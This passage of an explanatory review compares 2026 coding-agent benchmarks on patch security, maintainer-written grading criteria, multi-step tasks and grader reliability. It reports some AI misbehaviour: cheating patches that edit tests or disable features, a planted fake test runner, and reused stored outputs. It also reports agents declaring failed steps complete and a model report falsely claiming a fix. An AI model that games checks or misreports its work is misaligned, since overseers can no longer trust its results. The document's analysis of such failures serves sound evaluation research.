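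### Do higher scores go with fewer hidden defects?

Sun and colleagues found no clear difference in code quality between older and newer models on the tasks that both had solved, but this is weak evidence that quality stayed the same. In 66 of the 71 Claude pairs, the change in CodeQL warnings was the same for both models, and the result would not have been statistically significant even if the other five had all favoured one model. The comparison also leaves out the tasks that only the newer models could solve, whose patches may well be the messiest.

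In SlopCodeBench, GPT 5.5 had both the highest score and the least eroded code. Across all 15 models, higher scores tended to go with less erosion (a correlation of about −0.5), but without GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 the correlation is about 0.1. Kimi K2.6 matched GPT 5.4's score, but its code was much more eroded.

There is more data on security. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists 21 combinations of model and scaffold tested on SusVibes between February and May 2026. The combinations that passed more functional tests also produced more secure patches overall, with a correlation of about 0.7. That is expected, because a patch has to work before it can count as secure. The share of working patches that are secure is the better measure of hidden defects, and it barely correlates with the functional pass rate (about −0.1).

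GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 84.9% on functionality in Cursor, but 24.0% of GPT-5.5's patches were secure, compared with 11.2% of Opus 4.6's. Someone comparing only their pass rates would miss this difference.

Zhao and colleagues compared four models on the SusVibes tasks that all of them had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest at functionality, had the highest share of secure solutions (30.4%), while Claude 4 Sonnet, the strongest, had the lowest (18.3%). Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks with any scaffold, so a few tasks could account for the difference. In SecureVibeBench, by contrast, security roughly rose with correctness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote noticeably less secure code than DeepSeek-V3.1 despite similar correctness.

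Newer models have improved on both counts. In Endor Labs' later runs, about 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working patches and 32% of Claude Fable 5's were secure, compared with between 41% and 44% for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. These scores exclude solutions that the company judged to be memorised or copied. Including them would raise Opus 5's secure rate from 32.4% to 46.4% and put it ahead of Fable 5.1, so the ranking depends partly on how well an AI reviewer can identify such solutions.

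A larger share of secure patches doesn't necessarily mean fewer insecure ones. Claude Fable 5 produced about 108 working patches, of which 73 were insecure. Fable 5.1 produced 156, of which 89 were insecure, so a team that merged every working patch would have merged more insecure ones with the newer model. Finding the 67 secure patches would require reviewing all 156. Haynes, whose company sells security tools, estimates that this review would take $7,800 of an engineer's time, compared with $672 to run the model.

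## Late 2026: benchmarks that grade more than tests

When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, it called for experienced developers to write purpose-built benchmarks instead of reusing the tests attached to old fixes. Several companies now have such benchmarks. The people who write the tasks also write the grading criteria, which can cover things a project's own tests don't check, such as whether a patch fits the rest of the code. Other new benchmarks still rely on tests but set much longer tasks, or require the model to find out part of what the user wants.

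### Criteria from the people who merge the code

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, introduced the current version of its FrontierCode benchmark in *FrontierCode 2.0* on 27 October 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the grading criteria and built the tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the previous version, the criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, a clean build, and the project's style and conventions. The harness also runs hidden tests.

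A patch's score is a weighted total over the criteria, but a patch that misses any blocking criterion scores zero. Cognition reserves blocking criteria for faults that a maintainer would reject a patch for in code review. FrontierCode's maintainers write down their standards once and the benchmark applies them to each new model, whereas METR needed maintainers to read every patch.

Version 2.0 also puts more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness. These criteria check behaviour that the request doesn't mention but that a developer could infer from the request and the code. If a request reports a bug in one piece of code and a closely related piece has the same bug, the patch should fix both. What OpenAI calls an underspecified prompt also leaves out required behaviour, but gives the model no fair chance of inferring it. For example, nothing in the SymPy issue about a missing zero would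 lead a programmer to fix two other bugs.

The Django task django-11276 makes a good example of how the scoring works. It changes the codes that the function escape() writes, and another function, urlize(), has to read those codes. Trae's patch changed only escape(), and the developers' test passed it. Suppose a maintainer graded the same task in FrontierCode's way, with these invented criteria and weights:

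| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| escape() writes the new codes (blocking) | 40% | Met | Met |
| urlize() can still read them (blocking) | 30% | Missed | Met |
| The patch adds a useful test | 15% | Met | Missed |
| The code follows the project's conventions | 15% | Met | Met |
| **Weight earned** | | 70% | 85% |
| **Final score** | | 0% | 85% |

SWE-bench would pass both patches. Patch A is tidy, but it scores zero because, like Trae's patch, it leaves urlize() unable to read the new codes. This thoroughness criterion is fair, since anyone who changes how Django writes the codes can search the project for the code that reads them. Patch B loses 15 points for its missing test but meets both blocking criteria.

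Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions, each at its best reasoning effort:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
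| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models more clearly, with 28 points between first and last instead of 11. Scores fell overall partly because the tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average, and partly because the grading is stricter. The tasks have 43% more blocking criteria, and failing any one of them gives a score of zero.

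These scores are averages, not pass rates. A patch that misses a blocking criterion scores zero, and no patch can score above 100%, so the share of attempts that meet every blocking criterion must be at least as high as the average score. For Claude Opus 5.5, that share is at least 45.5%.

Cognition also stopped treating merged code as the standard. The reference solution differs from the change the project merged in 80% of the tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says its reviews often found edge cases in the merged code. One of its auditing agents also found a security vulnerability there, which the company reported to the maintainers. A model that memorised the merged fix might therefore still lose points.

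### Graders that have to pass a test

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, put more effort into checking the graders. The benchmark comes from Toptal, a company with a large network of freelance engineers. Seventeen of these engineers wrote the 100 tasks, which cover 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. The median request is 148 words long, about the same as in SWE-bench, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines rather than about 15. The engineers could not use bugs that already had a public fix, so a model should have no published solution to remember or look up.

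Their instructions also distinguish fair from unfair difficulty. A task may depend on an unwritten convention if the model can discover it from the code, but not on a fact that appears nowhere in the repository. If a task accepts only one implementation, the request must say so.

The build process runs each grader on three versions of the project. The reference solution must score 100%, while the untouched code and a version with only a new comment must both score zero. Like SWE-bench's check of its gold patches, this involves only one right answer. Nearly half of the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks therefore include further control patches, which the grader must also judge correctly:

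- In 35 tasks, a different correct solution has to pass. This looks for false rejections.
- In 30 tasks, a cheating patch has to fail. It might edit the tests, handle only the inputs that the grader uses, or disable the feature under test, much as GenProg's deletions did.
- In 42 tasks, a lazy patch that does little or nothing has to score low.

This improves on a single gold patch, but 65 of the tasks have no alternative solution. For the rest, the alternatives came from the benchmark team, and a model may solve the problem in a way the team didn't think of. Nobody knows yet how often the graders are wrong, but Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge check them against models' actual work.

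ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit. Its word for a condition that sets the score to zero is a "gate", while its "blockers" only cap the score. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, cᵢ the patch's result on it (from 0 to 1) and κ the cap, then

- score = 0 if the patch fails any gate,
- score = min(Σ wᵢcᵢ, κ) if it passes the gates but fails a blocker,
- score = Σ wᵢcᵢ otherwise.

If urlize() were a blocker with a 60% cap in the Django example, Patch A would score 60%, compared with zero under FrontierCode's rule and a full pass in SWE-bench.

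Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, at 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 63.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.5%. The top two models earned most of their scores through partial credit. Only 26.6% of Opus 5.5's runs and 23.4% of GPT-6 Astra's earned full marks, so the best score would be about 27% under an all-or-nothing rule like SWE-bench's.

The gates and caps had a fairly small effect on scores. Blockers capped 7.8% of all runs and gates reduced 2.3% to zero. Removing both rules would add 3.7 points to Claude Opus 5.5's score and leave the ranking unchanged. The clearest case Vrdoljak and colleagues give is a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a library for background work. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on all of their runs, while the much lower-ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Both strong models may have made the same serious mistake, or the grader may be faulty. OpenAI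 found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified after noticing that strong models failed the same tasks every time. An outsider would have to read the grader to know which explanation is right.

Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead is not statistically significant, and it also depends on how Vrdoljak and colleagues treated unfinished runs. They discarded and repeated any run that reached the step or output limit, which happened 27 times with Opus 5.5 and never with GPT-6 Astra. Counting those 27 runs as zeros alongside the 500 scored ones would lower Opus 5.5's average to roughly 63.9%, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's. Zero is probably too harsh, since an unfinished run could have earned partial credit, but a user whose agent ran out of steps would still count the run.

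The two models also differ in reliability. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five attempts on 47 tasks, but every time on only 9. GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, found a similar gap. Its best agent succeeded at least once in three runs on 84.0% of tasks and every time on 50.0%. An average score can hide this inconsistency, which matters to anyone who can't easily tell a good attempt from a bad one.

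### Tests written after the patch

SWE-Bench Pro's requests are long because they give the model the names that the tests use. The request for the Google Books feature has 6,008 characters and mentions about 39 names from the code. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* contrasts it with one of its own, a 639-character chat message that mentions none.

Requests can be short because an AI agent writes some of the tests after seeing the patch. Experts prepare a recipe of what to check for each task, and the agent turns it into tests that fit the submitted code. In the Pylint task, such an agent could have tested a solution whatever the model had named `get_annotation`.

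This removes one cause of false rejections, but the agent writes different tests for different patches, so a second run might reach a different verdict. An agent that reads the patch before writing the tests may also mistake some of the patch's behaviour for the intended behaviour, though the expert's recipe should limit this.

Senior SWE-Bench reports two scores, the rates of basic and "tasteful" solves. A basic solve passes every test, both those written in advance and those written for the patch. A tasteful solve must also score over half on a rubric, stay below a limit on bloat, and get more than 2 out of 5 both for following the project's practices and for taste compared with an expert's solution. Models can rank differently on the two scores. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* lists Gemini 3.7 Flash ahead of GLM-5.2 on basic solves, 44.2% to 35.8%, but behind it on tasteful solves,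 14.7% to 17.9%.

### Most of the tests, few of the assignments

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats coding agents as employees of an organisation and doesn't give them the full requirements at the start. Leading models pass about 63% of its fail-to-pass tests but complete fewer than 8% of the assignments.

The two figures look hard to reconcile, but a gap of this size can arise from arithmetic alone. If a model passes each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes all n tests of an assignment with probability pⁿ:

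| Tests in the assignment | p = 63% | p = 70% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 25% | 34% | 86% |
| 5 | 10% | 17% | 77% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 60% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 36% |

If tests were independent, a model that passes 63% of them would complete fewer than 8% of assignments with six or more tests. In practice, several tests may depend on the same function and pass or fail together. If all of an assignment's tests did so, the model would complete 63% of assignments, however many tests each one had. A completion rate below 8% therefore means that models often do part of an assignment and miss the rest.

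Giving the models the full requirements left the completion rate unchanged. This may mean that the main obstacle is the models' ability to do the work rather than missing information. But the models could also have improved without much change in the completion rate, because it is so low. In the table, raising the per-test pass rate from 63% to 70% raises completion of a ten-test assignment only from 1% to 3%, which would be easy to miss.

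Full requirements did help elsewhere. *SWE-Clar* (2026) uses real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork and lets agents clarify an incomplete request before they write the program. Clarification improved the nine models' results overall, but closed only part of the gap between working from the incomplete request and working from the full one. Ambig-SWE's results followed the same pattern. Both obstacles probably matter, and which one shows up probably depends on how close the models are to finishing the job.

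### Five to fifteen requests in a row

Most benchmarks give the model one request and a codebase that other people wrote. In the earlier SlopCodeBench, agents extend their own programs. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) does this on a larger scale, with 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each. Every step is a complete request with a time limit of two to four hours, and starts from the code the agent left after the previous one.

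In one task, the agent writes a Lua interpreter in Java, starting with Lua 5.1 and moving through each version to 5.5. Version 5.3 adds a separate type for whole numbers, which changes some numerical results, so the agent has to alter behaviour that an earlier step required while keeping everything else. In other tasks, the agent speeds up a library one part at a time, adds the features of a project's later releases, or moves an old web application to newer software.

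Zeng and colleagues tried to avoid hidden requirements by basing each request and its tests on the same published source, such as the language's specification and official test suite. The tests interact with the program only from outside, for instance through its command line. Two rounds of expert reviewers compared each request with its tests.

They also tried to cheat their own graders before release. In a Java project, they planted a fake test runner that reported every test as passed, much as patches to PHP could once break the script that graded them. In a cryptography task, reusing stored outputs produced an apparent 194-fold speedup, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. The final graders block both tricks.

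A task counts as solved only if the agent passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving 18.5% of tasks in an average attempt, although it passed 56.8% of the individual steps. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded in any of four attempts.

Here the assumption of independence errs in the other direction, by underestimating the completion rate. If Opus 5.5 had a 56.8% chance of passing each step regardless of the others, it would complete 1.1% of tasks with eight steps, the median length, and 5.9% of tasks with five, the minimum. Its actual completion rate is three times the five-step figure because successes cluster. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

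One mistake surely does ruin the later work sometimes, but the same pattern would appear if some tasks were easier than others, or some models better. To separate these explanations, an agent would have to start each step from a correct version of the previous one. Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment for the future.

Agents seldom failed for lack of time, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. Judging from a sample of final reports, the agent declared the step complete without naming any fault in 52% of failed steps. Agents tended to stop when the public tests or their own tests passed, but their own tests contained the same misreadings as their code. One agent building a page-layout engine passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only 2 public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden tests.

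*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows that a benchmark could miss failures if it tested only the latest request. It gives agents chains of 20 requests, one after another. Depending on the model, the code passed the tests for the last request in 84% to 94% of chains that reached a final state. But in 29% to 55% of those successes, at least one test from an earlier request or the original project was failing.

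Taking over someone else's unfinished project may be just as hard. In *Take It From Here* (2026), the best of six model-scaffold combinations met every requirement for 4 of the benchmark's 37 targets (10.81%), so the ranking among the six means very little.

These scores may soon be outdated. Zeng and colleagues and Vrdoljak and colleagues all tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and both models now have successors. On *sudo L7* (2026), which has 60 tasks meant for very senior engineers, Claude Fable 5.2 passes 52.2% of attempts, 20 percentage points more than Fable 5.1. On CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 68.2%, compared with 50.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

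### How far to trust the new graders

Maintainers' criteria are partly matters of opinion. METR's maintainers rejected some patches that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer of a FrontierCode project might well have written different criteria. If a debatable criterion is blocking, failing it alone can reduce an otherwise good score to zero.

Two examples from sudo L7 show the value and the drawback of such judgements. Claude Opus 5.5 built a system for splitting donations, with 267 passing tests, in a project that already had one. A reviewer should catch this duplication, which functional tests would miss. In another task, Opus 5.5 or an earlier Opus model repaired more than Sonnet did, but the whole attempt failed because its report opened by claiming to have fixed a labelling problem when known faults remained. A false report is a serious fault in an assistant, though some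 users would still prefer the version with more repairs.

Using language models as graders adds another source of error, and benchmarks differ widely in how much they do this. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, criteria judged by a model carry 0.85% of the total weight, so even large errors there would hardly change the scores. Senior SWE-Bench uses models both to write tests and to judge taste. In SWEPATCHTEST, the tests written by the best setup accepted only half of the patches labelled correct. That is some reason for caution, though those models worked from the issue without an expert's recipe.

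Carefully designed tasks are expensive, so the new benchmarks are small. For Claude Opus 5.5's score, ExpertCrowd-SWE reports a margin of ±4.7 points from the choice of tasks and ±1.9 points from variation between repeated runs. A leaderboard that reported only the second margin would make its ranking look more certain than it is. Toptal keeps 76 of the benchmark's 100 tasks private, which protects them from contamination but leaves only 24 for outsiders to audit.

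Selecting tasks because current models fail them is a bigger problem, and Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their final 100 this way. The method keeps a benchmark from becoming too easy, but it also tends to raise the share of faulty tasks. If 5 of 100 candidate tasks are impossible because of a bad grader, a model that solves 80% of the sound ones will fail 19 sound tasks and all 5 faulty ones. A benchmark made only from those 24 failures would be 21% faulty, compared with 5% for the original set. ExpertCrowd-SWE awards partial credit and its reviewers checked every task, so its share of faulty tasks is probably much lower, but selecting tasks that models fail still tends to increase it.

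The scores are also hard to interpret as a general level of skill because the tasks were picked for difficulty. A 67.3% average on them is compatible with near-perfect work on ordinary tasks. Engineers also tried out their draft tasks on Claude Opus 5, which could put models with similar weaknesses at a disadvantage, though Opus 5.5 still came first.

Most of these benchmarks come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Cognition sells a coding agent and would benefit if its own model, SWE-2, ranked well. Its results don't look slanted that way, since SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models under the new version. Snorkel AI supplies data to AI developers, and Toptal has a network of experts who write tasks for evaluating models, so both would benefit from showing that models still need expert-made material. These interests don't make the findings false, but they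 are a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check, including for Cognition's claim that the first FrontierCode had an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes a rule to deal with this, in an article accepted by the journal *Communications of the ACM*: no leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would accompany the score wherever somebody publishes it, and would include the following:

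- **Human review.** It would describe how people checked the tasks and what they removed. OpenAI's two audits would have needed a verdict on each task as well as the totals. ExpertCrowd-SWE records why its reviewers turned down 13 submissions, but not how many finished tasks it dropped for being too easy.
- **Hidden requirements.** It would list the interface details that the tests silently assume. For the Pylint task, this would have been the name `get_annotation`.
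- **Leakage.** It would explain what the benchmark's owners did to keep solutions away from models. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared their tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets, removed each project's later history and cut off internet access.
- **Remaining uncertainty.** It would state how much doubt the checks leave. For SWE-Bench Pro, this could have included the gap between the counts from OpenAI's two reviews.
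- **A second score.** If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show the result on that part as well. A reader could then see how much of a lead survives.

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to the private benchmarks in AI companies' announcements. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. Companies also print warnings beside scores without changing how they use the scores. In the same announcement, OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro and still reported the model's score.

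Most of these items would take little work to provide, because the benchmark's builders already have the information. The list of hidden requirements is harder to provide for the newest benchmarks. FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria test whether a model can infer unstated requirements, so publishing them for tasks in use would give away the answers. Cognition could publish the criteria for retired tasks, or let an outside auditor read all of them and report how many a competent developer could have inferred.
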